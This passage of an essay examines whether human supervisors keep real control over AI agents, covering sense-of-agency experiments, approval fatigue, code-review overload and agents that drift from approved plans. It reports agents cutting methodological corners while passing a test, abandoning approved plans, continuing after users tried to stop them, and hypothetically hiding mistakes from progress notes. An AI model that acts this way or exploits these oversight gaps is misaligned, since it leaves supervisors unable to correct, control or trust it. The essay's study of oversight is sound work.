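Machine assistance had the opposite effect in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015). Seventeen students had to steer a moving dot into a square in one corner of a screen as quickly as possible. Each tap on the left or right key turned the dot by 10 degrees, after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half of the 60 trials, the dot obeyed every key press. In the other half, whenever the dot was heading roughly towards the square, the program ignored any key press that would have turned it away. After each trial, the students rated from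 1 to 9 how much they had controlled the dot.

| Delay before the dot turned | Key presses ignored in assisted trials | Effect of assistance on time taken | Effect of assistance on felt control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 31.5% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| 400 ms | 43.5% | Faster | Higher |
| 700 ms | 50.4% | Faster | Higher |

At the longest delay, the students felt more in control when the program discarded half of their key presses than when it carried out all of them. The experimenters had warned them that the dot would sometimes be out of their control, but only one student noticed that the program was discarding key presses as the dot moved toward the square.

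Wen and colleagues attribute this to "goal-directed inference". When people can't easily tell which key press produced which turn, they judge their control by how well the task is going. When the link is clear, as with the shortest delay, they can compare each turn with what they expected. This explanation is plausible, but the results with the shortest delay don't test it well. Assistance made no clear difference to the students' performance there, so they had no clear improvement from which to infer greater control.

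The paper's statistical model also offers less support than its perfect fit to the data suggests. It has so many paths between so few variables that it would have fitted almost any data well. In the model, assistance raises felt control only by improving performance, while delay lowers felt control both directly and by worsening performance. But the experiment measured both performance and felt control as outcomes, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish whether one caused the other.

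Performance cannot fully explain how much control the students felt. With assistance, they did at least about as well at a delay of 400 milliseconds as they did without it at 100, but they still felt less in control, so the delay itself seems to have weakened that feeling.

Other experiments make it less likely that people are failing to notice the help. Metcalfe and Greene had participants move a box along a track to catch falling Xs and avoid Os. In one condition, the game counted an X as caught even when the box only came near it. Participants' sense of control still followed their scores. Inoue, Takeda and Kimura told people beforehand that a machine would assist them, and Tiebosch reports that better performance still made them feel more in control. A warning label on an agent, such as "this system may override your commands", may therefore do little to correct users' sense of control.

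### Why do the experiments disagree?

Part of the answer is probably that people feel in control only if they can take credit for the result. The students in the dot task were pressing keys throughout, so when the dot reached the square, they could reasonably think they had steered it there. A participant who watches a computer choose, enter and execute a heading can't think this about the plane.

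In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021), people followed a moving target with a joystick. They felt more in control as the computer took over more of the work, but this feeling weakened once automation exceeded 90%, although performance was still improving.

A supervisor is hard to place on such a scale. If she gives the storage agent one instruction and it issues 1,000 commands, the agent performs 99.9% of the actions, but she set the only goal. An experiment on moving a cursor can't determine which of these matters more to her.

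The measures may explain some of the disagreement. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) used binding alone. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. A sound followed, and they estimated the delay. The study excluded six of the 40 people recruited because their estimates were too weakly related to the true delays. In some trials participants chose the key themselves, while in others an assistance system chose and they had to press the key it selected. On average, the system performed worse than the participants, about as well, or better, and in half the trials it displayed how confident it was.

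Binding was strongest with the least reliable system. Participants underestimated the interval by 159 milliseconds with that system, 146 with the moderately reliable one and 127 with the most reliable. Yet they agreed least with the least reliable system's choices and rated it the least useful. When the system did not display its confidence, they underestimated the interval by 156 milliseconds if it had chosen for them and by 121 if they had chosen for themselves. If stronger binding means feeling more in control, people felt more in control when a machine made the choice, which is the opposite of what happened in the flight task.

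Vantrepotte and colleagues propose that binding reflects the effort people put into the task. People work harder with an unreliable system because it needs closer attention. In Pacherie's terms, strong binding would then indicate the feeling of having to exert control rather than the feeling of being in control. A supervisor with strong binding might therefore be struggling with an unreliable agent.

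They had predicted the effect of reliability in advance, which counts in favour of this idea. But they did not measure effort directly, and effort does not obviously explain why binding was stronger when participants only had to press the key they were given. They also did not ask participants to rate their control, because this might have influenced what participants said about the system's acceptability. It is therefore unknown whether participants thought they had more control with the worst system.

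### Giving an instruction to a computer

A person who steers a dot or avoids a cloud acts from moment to moment. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle ran two online experiments on something closer to delegation, in which a person gives a command and the computer acts on it.

In one experiment, with 35 participants in the analysis, a key press caused a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square moved in that direction. In one condition, participants chose the direction with an arrow key. In the other, they pressed the spacebar and the computer chose at random. Participants showed binding between their key press and the beep but not between the beep and the voice, and they overestimated the time between the voice and the square's movement. Choosing the direction made no difference to these results.

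The other experiment, with 47 participants in the analysis, removed the beep and added points to gain or lose. The voice responded directly to the key press, and a small ghost moved left or right, which gained or lost the participant ten points. In some trials, participants could choose the direction, and they chose the one that gained points 99% of the time. In other trials, they pressed the spacebar and the direction was random. Participants showed binding between the key press and the voice, but not between the voice and the ghost's movement, and again it made no difference whether they had chosen the direction.

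Their judgements followed a different pattern. When asked how much they had caused the ghost's movement, participants who had chosen its direction mostly said they had caused it. Those who had pressed the spacebar mostly said they had not, even when the ghost happened to collect the points.

These judgements were more accurate than the binding, at least about direction. An arrow key determined where the ghost went and the spacebar did not, and people's answers reflected this difference while their time estimates did not. The judgements also show a limit to goal-directed inference. In the dot task, success made people feel in control, but here a lucky success did not, presumably because anyone could see that the spacebar didn't affect the direction. People may rely on results mainly when they can't work out what their own commands did. A supervisor reading an agent's progress notes is more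 likely to be in that position than someone pressing an arrow key.

The evidence that binding stops before the outcome is weaker than it looks. Didion and colleagues first used regression to remove the effect of each interval's length, then tested whether the remaining errors differed from zero. Errors that remain after an ordinary regression average zero over the whole set, so if people underestimate one interval by more than average, they will seem to overestimate another. The experiments show less binding for the outcome than for the computer's response, but they don't clearly show that there was none for the outcome. Participants also never estimated the full time from their own key press to the ghost's movement, the interval that would matter most for someone who gives an instruction and waits for a result.

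Experiments in which people direct other people have had similar results. In Pfister's experiment, the leader showed binding for the follower's key press but not for its effect. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard found that people had a stronger sense of agency over an outcome when they acted themselves than when they ordered someone else to act.

Didion and colleagues cite findings that spoken commands can weaken binding and that tapping one's own skin instead of a button can strengthen it. But the same command gives a person the same control whether they speak, type or tap it, provided that the machine registers it equally well. A supervisor who talks to her agent might therefore feel less involved than one who types, even though both can make it do the same things.

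Didion and colleagues stress that these results all come from key presses and a simple game. The computer responded in under a second, and when the participant chose a direction, the computer always followed it. An AI agent, by contrast, has to interpret its instructions. A supervisor who typed "clear out the old logs" gave a fairly specific command, and she might judge herself the cause of whatever followed, even though the agent decided which logs counted as old.

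### An agent that asks when it detects a risk

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of perceived control with an agent built on a language model. The 450 participants first supplied personal information, including some they did not want others to know. An agent then took part in a group chat on their behalf, either a weekly meeting with colleagues or a family discussion of a trip. The colleagues and relatives were scripted programs.

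The agents came in three versions. The first needed the participant's approval for every message. The second sent messages by itself but stopped to ask the participant when a separate model detected sensitive information. The third sent every message itself, and the participant could only watch. The experimenters also varied how much of the participant's information the agent could use.

People whose agent asked only about risky messages felt more in control than those who approved every message. The estimated difference was 0.48, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.84, so the true effect could be small. But the people who felt more in control had less power over the conversation, because they could stop or rewrite only the messages their agent flagged.

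Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests may tire people and push responsibility onto them. Tiredness seems an unlikely cause in this experiment, because the agents wrote only five messages for each of the 450 people. Perhaps a request that comes just when something is wrong reassures people that the agent has detected the problem. They may then feel in control because they trust it to involve them.

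It is unclear whether the selective requests also improved people's actual oversight. When the agent had access to everything, 68% of the participants with selective requests recognised that its messages had revealed sensitive information, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who could only watch. Zhang and colleagues treat this as an improvement, but with about 50 people in each group, the difference between 68% and 62% is three people.

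The detector also missed about 16% of the sensitive messages, which an agent with selective requests would send without asking. The participant cannot tell a missed message from a safe one. If the storage agent asks its supervisor whenever it finds that a folder is in use, she will feel well informed, but she will feel the same on the day it fails to detect finance's copying.

### Do these feelings support the tracking condition?

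According to Tiebosch, experiments like the one with the dot support the idea that a system is under meaningful human control when it responds to human reasons. The program put a distant reason ("reach the square") ahead of a nearer one ("turn left now"), much as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's illustrative rule would require, and the students felt more in control as a result. Tiebosch concludes that responding to people's intentions matters more for control than obeying each of their commands, and proposes using measures such as binding to evaluate whether a system is under meaningful human control.

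Tracking depends on what a system would do if the person's reasons were different, but nobody's reasons changed in the dot task. Every student wanted the dot in the square, which was also the program's built-in target. If a student had decided halfway that she wanted the dot in another corner, the program would have ignored every attempt to turn the dot away as long as it was heading roughly towards the square. The dot served the students' goal only because that goal happened to match the program's, yet they felt more in control than when the dot followed their commands.

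Tiebosch also cites a virtual-reality experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, who halved the visible error in people's movements. Participants felt more agency over the object they were moving, although what they saw no longer matched where their hand was. Tiebosch takes this to show that agreement between intention and outcome sustains the sense of agency. It does, but the display created part of that agreement. A storage agent that left half its mistakes out of its progress notes might similarly make its supervisor feel more in control, but it would not give her more control.

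Tiebosch argues that when automation lowers people's sense of agency, the machine must have departed from what they intended. On this view, participants in the flight task felt less agency because the computer took away their decisions, and they might have kept the feeling if they had been able to override its choice. That prediction is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it.

The thesis interprets a driving experiment by Yun and colleagues similarly. Automated steering lowered most drivers' sense of agency but raised it for one participant, who had no driving licence. Tiebosch suggests that the experienced drivers had detailed intentions that the automation violated, while the beginner mainly wanted to stay on the road. This is possible, but it rests on one person. More generally, if researchers infer how well the machine matched people's intentions from how strongly those people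 felt in control, no result could count against the theory. Testing it would require measuring the match separately.

Binding would be a poor test of meaningful human control. In the other experiments, it was strongest with an assistance system that performed worse than the people using it, and it did not differ between commands that decided the ghost's direction and commands that left it to chance. A company that used binding to choose its storage agent could pick the least reliable one.

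Tiebosch also claims that a strong sense of agency helps to meet the tracing condition, because people who feel that they brought about an outcome tend to take responsibility for it. Taking responsibility may make supervisors more careful, but it doesn't give them the understanding of the agent that tracing requires.

A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. When people say how much control they have, they seem to consider whether they achieved their goal as well as whether the machine followed their commands. This fits the philosophical claim that operating a machine directly is only one way of controlling it. The experiments are therefore some evidence about what people mean by control, but not evidence that a particular machine gives them control.

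### What a supervisor can learn from the feeling

For motor control, the feeling gives some information about delay. In the dot task, ratings of control fell when the delay rose from 100 to 400 milliseconds, and fell again at 700, so a supervisor who finds the stop button sluggish has a good reason to time it. A button that feels responsive may still be unreliable, because even with the shortest delay, students felt as much in control when the dot did not follow almost a third of their key presses as when it followed them all. The supervisor also can't learn from the feeling whether the agent's individual commands are correct, since she neither gives nor feels them.

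Situational control depends on facts the supervisor may never learn. A message in the group chat could be well written but wrong for its readers. Among participants who approved every message, 38% did not recognise that the agent had revealed information they had marked as private. A supervisor who misses such a problem has no reason to feel less in control, so her feeling of control shows at most that she hasn't noticed anything wrong.

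The feeling of control is probably least reliable as a guide to rational control. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these experiments involved a machine that worked for hours on its own plan or reached its goal by breaking another commitment. But they do suggest that success makes people feel in control when they can't easily trace what their commands did, and a supervisor who sees only the falling storage bill is in that position.

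Losing the feeling of control deserves more attention than having it. People in the flight task felt less agency when the computer took over their decisions, and they did have less control. If the supervisor no longer feels that the plan is hers, she should reread it. She may find nothing wrong, but checking takes little effort.

The company could also measure how reliable her feeling of control is. After each test on copies of the data, a colleague could ask her how much in control she had felt before telling her the result. If her ratings are as high when she missed a planted problem as when she caught it in time, the company should ignore them when deciding how much to let the agent do.

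## Can a supervisor notice a problem and intervene in time?

Situational control over an agent requires four steps, and the intervention fails if any one of them fails. On the storage job, suppose the agent is about to empty the log folder while finance is copying files from it. The supervisor has to notice that someone is using the folder, understand that the auditors need those files, decide whether to pause the agent or redirect it, and make that decision take effect before the files are permanently deleted. If each step succeeds nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all four succeed only about two-thirds of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66).

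### Watching a machine that usually works

Long before AI agents existed, psychologists found weaknesses at every step from noticing a problem to intervening. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines operators in process industries, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, then leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that people are badly suited to this role.

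Human supervisors are bad at noticing rare faults. Vigilance experiments dating back to Norman Mackworth's work in 1950 found that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Bainbridge concludes that an automatic alarm has to watch for rare faults instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, just as a supervisor can click "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

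Supervisors can also become complacent. When a machine has worked well for a long time, checking it seems a waste of effort, so they stop trying to watch it. This differs from a lapse in vigilance, in which attention fades despite the effort to watch. Complacency is hard to train away because the judgement behind it is often reasonable.

To correct a fault, an operator also needs to know what state the system is in. Bainbridge observes that operators who run a process by hand carry predictions and half-made decisions about it in their heads, which take time to build up. Some came to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been monitoring and must suddenly act has minimal information to work with. If finance rings the storage supervisor at two in the afternoon, she first has to find out what the agent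 has deleted since the morning and what it is doing now.

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this "out-of-the-loop" problem with a navigation task that was partly or wholly taken over by an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice. They measured people's situation awareness, roughly their understanding of what was happening and what it meant. When the expert system failed, lower awareness was associated with slower decisions. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept, and Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working with information to passively receiving it. Researchers then began to study intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved, as in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). We can't infer from a laboratory navigation task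 how much time the supervisor of an AI agent would lose, but that supervisor receives information at least as passively as the people in the experiment.

Automation can make a problem harder to notice. Bainbridge points out that automatic control may compensate for a fault until the fault is too large to control, so the operator sees no warning trend. An AI agent that works around every failed command could have the same effect, because its log would show steady progress.

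Bainbridge argues that a computer may consider more factors than a person can, and do it faster, so a supervisor can't check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly. The supervisor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the supervisor's judgement should prevail. Bainbridge also cites a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the added work of checking the computer.

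This argument is strongest where the supervisor would have to redo the agent's reasoning. She can't compare forty thousand folders as fast as the agent, but to protect the audit she only needs to know that finance is using the folder. The agent lacks that information, and for this kind of problem her judgement can be better than the agent's.

### Does reliability make supervision worse?

In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues described a "control problem" in which people become complacent, over-reliant or too timid to object when they deal with a reliable autonomous system. They argued that the problem grows as the system becomes more reliable. They concluded that, with some exceptions, organisations should not use such tools for high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than people at the task. Bainbridge had argued earlier that operators of the most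 successful automated systems may need the most training, because they rarely need to intervene and so get the least practice.

AI users also describe becoming less vigilant. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), twelve regular users recalled times when they had accepted AI output without properly evaluating it. One, who had examined the system's work closely at first, said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

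A more reliable agent can do less damage even if its supervisor catches a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose an agent makes ten harmful mistakes a month and its supervisor catches seven, so three get through. If a better model makes one mistake a month and she catches none, only one gets through. The company is safer, although her supervision now adds nothing. It gets into trouble if it doesn't realise this and gives the new agent access to the tax records because "a person checks everything". It could also get into trouble if the one remaining mistake is much worse than the ten it replaced.

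### Approval fatigue

Approval requests are meant to help supervisors notice problems, but people who receive many of them tend to stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue" and reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because most commands are routine. If one in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%. Someone has to plant a harmful command to find out whether reviewers are reading the requests.

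Anthropic tested whether supervisors would stop a dangerous action, using 1,053 paid professional testers who believed they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no dangerous effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

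Supervisors doing their own work might do better, because the testers were in a test environment with none of their own code to lose. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment for the dangerous request at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may just have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing these requests with an automated check by default, so an independent replication would be valuable. Even if supervisors at work caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, most would still get through.

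Many users don't see the agent's requests for permission. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, typed instructions that let an agent do almost anything on a computer. These users can still watch the agent, but nothing prompts them to look before it acts.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they still exercise some judgement. The difference may be partly because rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes, while a single command leaves little to discuss. Plans also come up less often and give users more to think about.

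### Mistakes that look like success

Dissanayake and colleagues found that reviewing finished work has its own difficulties. In their study, 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, contained a plausible defect that caused no outward failure, or contained a defect that made the automatic checks fail. The experimenters recorded what participants clicked and looked at, along with physiological signals such as heart rate variability, and asked them about their own oversight.

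Participants readily identified faulty code when a check failed. When no check failed, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. Many of them had looked for problems, but their checks were too generic to expose this one. Others noticed evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

On the storage job, confirming that the bill has fallen would be a generic check, because the bill falls whichever files the agent deletes. Comparing the deleted files with the list finance needs would be a diagnostic check, but the supervisor will only think of it if she already suspects that the two might overlap.

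Several of the interviewed users realised they weren't paying attention only when something went visibly wrong. One said that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it". A visible failure therefore alerts the supervisor, as Bainbridge's alarm would, but it may come after the damage is done. Some agents alert the supervisor themselves. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) mentions CowPilot, a web agent that asks a person for help when it gets stuck and performs better as a result. However, the storage agent would not get stuck on the log folder, because the deletion may succeed even if someone is using the folder.

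### Making the intervention work

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies ways in which interaction between people and agents goes wrong. It puts 60 of 695 cases under "no timely intervention", which includes agents that completed a consequential action without pausing for approval. In another 42, someone recognised a problem and tried to stop the system, override it or hand over to a person, but this did not restore control. For instance, users of Replika, a companion chatbot, reported that it kept making sexual advances after they rejected them.

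These counts show that an agent can keep going even after a supervisor has noticed a problem and tried to stop it. We can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because a collection of failures excludes the cases where someone pressed stop and the agent stopped.

How soon a supervisor must act depends on whether she can undo the harm, and she usually can. In Anthropic's sample of about a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though that is still roughly 8,000 actions. As with its other classifications, Anthropic made this estimate with only a partial view of its customers' systems.

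Bainbridge advises that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Permanent deletion at 50 files a second is one of these processes, as the timing of the stop command showed.

### When agents produce more than people can review

Supervision also takes time, and agents can increase the amount of work to check much faster than a company can find reviewers. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version.

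*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper's preferred estimate of the increase associated with AI use is smaller, a factor of about 1.5, because it excludes changes that affected everyone at the company. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level while the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer faced about twice as many.

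| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a human without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| With an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The shares understate the change because there were 310 pull requests afterwards for every 100 before. On that scale, the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, while the number that no second person had reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout and handled the extra load mostly by approving without comment.

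He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change ("reverts") fell slightly. This may be partly because the lost human review had not been doing much, and partly because automated reviewers caught defects that people used to catch. In the weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature, which is some further evidence that quality didn't collapse.

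Neither rate measures review very well, though. Reviewers control the merge rate, so it would stay high if they became more lenient. Developers revert a change only after someone finds a defect in it, so unnoticed defects don't affect the revert rate. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times the earlier level, and their share fell only because other pull requests rose more. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. Their data are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't show whether a reviewer would catch a rare and serious mistake. The data also don't record how carefully each developer supervised the agent before submitting its work, and that supervision might have made up for some of the lost review.

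Reviewers do seem to scrutinise AI-written code. At this company, pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. On GitHub, according to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), the pull requests of four out of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, although they were merged slightly faster. At the 224 organisations studied in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), all of which develop AI or run large AI projects, humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. But the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a minority of very productive contributors may account for it.

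Open-source projects seem to be more casual about review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person together with an AI were closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code went through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. One would expect the opposite if reviewers focused on the code most likely to contain mistakes.

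The amount of review a company needs also depends on the agent, and can differ even between agents with similar accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review in 39.2% of cases and the other in 29.6%. Many organisations keep review manageable by keeping runs short. The same paper cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Short runs leave the supervisor less to reconstruct each time, but she has to step in more often.

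### Two hundred requests a day

A hypothetical example shows what review can achieve when harmful actions are rare. Suppose the storage agent sends its supervisor 200 approval requests a day, of which 2 are harmful. She stops 70% of the harmful ones and wrongly stops 5% of the harmless ones. On an average day, the results are:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stops it | 1.4 | 9.9 | 11.3 |
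| She approves it | 0.6 | 188.1 | 188.7 |
| Total | 2 | 198 | 200 |

Only about one in eight of the supervisor's stops is right (1.4 of 11.3 a day). She wrongly stops just 5% of harmless requests, but there are 99 times as many of these as harmful ones. She still lets three harmful actions through in a five-day week.

At 15 seconds per request, the supervisor spends 50 minutes a day on review. If sorting out each wrongly stopped request takes another 5 minutes, that adds nearly 50 minutes a day, so she spends about 71 minutes for every harmful action she catches. That is little time to prevent the loss of a year of tax records but a lot to save a duplicate photograph.

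Seventy per cent is a generous assumption. If she caught only 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, she would stop about one every four days and approve more than eight a week.

Now suppose a new model makes harmful requests a tenth as often, once every five days, and she stays as careful as before. About one in 72 of the requests she stops is now harmful. For weeks, she will find that almost every request she stopped was fine, while her colleagues complain about the delays. If she responds by stopping fewer requests, she will also miss more of the harmful ones, unless she gets better at telling them apart. A supervisor can therefore become complacent while responding sensibly to her own experience.

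If the company doubles the agent's work instead, she has 400 requests a day. She can spend 100 minutes on them, or keep to 50 minutes and give each one seven and a half seconds. Reviewers at the company He and colleagues studied faced a similar choice, and many of the added reviews were approvals without comment.

### Do experienced supervisors interrupt better?

Perhaps a good supervisor shouldn't be reading 200 requests. In Anthropic's earlier usage data, experienced Claude Code users approved fewer actions by hand than new users but interrupted more often, perhaps because they save their attention for important moments. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when necessary, and that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

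The figures for approval fatigue support half of this reply. If people catch few dangerous commands by reading every request, they don't lose much by giving it up. There is less evidence for the other half, that experienced users are better at interrupting. Anthropic sorted the reasons for interruptions across all users, and 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users interrupt in about 9% of turns, so if the same shares hold for them, they interrupt to add context or correct something in about 3% of turns. The data don't show whether those corrections came in time.

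Experience may not explain the higher rate, either. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input from a person. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the start from those who gave up after twenty. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent probably needed less help, so fewer interventions don't necessarily mean worse supervision.

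There is better evidence that experienced supervisors do part of their work before the agent starts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four kinds of oversight: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works, and reviewing the result. A developer who has already restricted an agent to a copy of the code can approve its commands automatically at little risk, so a high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean she is careless.

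To compare experienced and new supervisors fairly, researchers would have to plant the same problems in both groups' work, and neither the usage data nor the interviews come from such a test. Anthropic also points out that software is unusually well suited to supervision by interruption, because people can test code before they release it. The storage supervisor has no such test for whether finance needs a folder. If she has a live list of files in use, she could reasonably stop reading every request and watch the list instead. Without one, she won't know from her experience with the agent that the audit has begun.

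## How does long-horizon planning by the agent weaken rational control?

The storage supervisor could learn from a live list of files in use that the audit has begun, but not that the agent has abandoned the plan she approved. Noticing the change of plan is part of rational control, which concerns whether the steps of a plan serve the overall goal and agree with the company's other commitments. Long-horizon planning, in which an agent chooses, orders and revises many dependent steps over hours or days, can weaken rational control even if nobody changes the supervisor's instruction, because the agent's choices determine what her goal means in practice.

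Two runs of the storage job could both cut the bill by 20% and keep all legally required records, but one might delete the company's old marketing films and the other might leave it with one fewer backup copy. If the supervisor would have objected to one of these results and had no chance to prevent it, she has lost some rational control, even though the agent did what she asked. She may not notice this loss of control, because the bill fell as she expected.

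### From goal to plan to execution

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) uses the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a person asks an agent to do and what it does. The agent has to turn the goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either step. It may misread the goal, fill in missing details with wrong assumptions, or cut corners when a tool fails. A person who gives an agent a goal delegates discretion over how to pursue it as well as the actions themselves, whereas a person who fastens a seatbelt delegates only an action.

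Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One task used video of fruit flies near a small light that switched on and off. The researchers expected the agent to work out each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the flies. Instead, the agent used a single fly's data to stand for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the range the test accepted. The lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

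The goal was sound and the result was acceptable, but the agent had left out the step needed to make the comparison scientifically meaningful. With a less typical fly, the answer would also have been wrong. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows why a supervisor can't judge the agent's steps by looking only at the goal and the result.

### Choices that the goal leaves open

Suppose the storage bill is $10,000 a month, so the agent has to save $2,000. Deleting old server logs saves $800. It could save the other $1,200 by keeping two backup copies of everything instead of three, or by moving the photo archive to slower storage. Both options keep every record the law requires. Fewer backups make it more likely that a hardware failure will destroy files, while slower storage would make designers wait hours to open an old photograph.

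The supervisor didn't mention backups or designers because she didn't think of them. When the agent chooses an option, it decides whether the safety of the company's files matters more than the convenience of its designers. The proximity scale would not determine which aim takes priority, because both are about equally distant from the action.

The developers whom Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed often found that they had unintentionally left such choices open. One explained, "If you provide a high level plan, you get high level code." In his example, someone describes a journey from X to Y with a break at T, and the agent builds exactly that route, but the developer also wanted a setting for the length of the break. Another developer had learned not to leave an agent entirely alone on a project, because it would make an important technical decision in one part and a different one in another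 part hours later. A storage agent that worked this way might protect the backups in one folder and delete them in another.

Longer instructions help only up to a point. The biology laboratory debated whether to give agents a minimal prompt, with only the goal, the data and the desired output, or a maximal one that added intermediate steps and advice on handling the files. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt. But Passi and Singh point out that spelling out every important detail takes the user so much work that it defeats the purpose of delegating. To rule out every unwelcome way of saving $2,000, the supervisor would have to find the options herself, which is most of the planning.

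### Plans that change after approval

Approving a plan gives the supervisor a say in these choices, as long as the agent keeps to it. Suppose that at nine she approves a plan to move the photo archive to slower storage. At eleven, the agent finds that the slower storage doesn't accept files as large as the company's photographs, so it removes the third backup copy instead.

Tracking control includes revising a blocked plan, as the woman with the dry tap does when she goes out for a bottle of water. But when the storage agent revises its plan, it can check the new one only against the commitments in its instructions and records, and the supervisor has checked only the old one.

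Security engineers know a similar fault as "time of check to time of use", in which a program checks that something is safe, but that thing changes before the program relies on it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* applies the idea to permissions that people give to agents. A permission that was valid when someone granted it may no longer be valid, or match what the person meant, by the time the agent acts on it. The storage company's records would contain the supervisor's approval of a plan at nine, even though the agent carried out a different plan.

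*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) calls the mismatch between an agent's stated plan and its actions the "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap". In one of the three set-ups it compares, a planner writes a plan and passes it to an executor, but the software doesn't make the executor follow it. Enforcing the plan wouldn't always help, because the plan may suit the task badly. For example, a storage agent that had to follow the nine o'clock plan would have got stuck on the photographs.

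The supervisor therefore needs to be told about revisions that change what the company gives up, but not about every failed command. Some agents display a "live plan" that changes as they work, but she would still have to be watching it at eleven and realise that an entry such as "reduce redundancy" meant losing a backup.

### Instructions that drop out of the working context

An agent can also lose track of what its supervisor told it. On a long job, the record that the software sends with every request outgrows the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. Most agents handle this through compaction, in which the model summarizes the work so far, the software discards the full record, and the agent continues from the summary.

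Agents often summarise their context long before the context window is full. According to *Slipstream* (2026), models become less accurate as the context grows, even when it still contains all the relevant information. An early instruction can therefore lose its influence while it is still in the context, or be left out of the summary.

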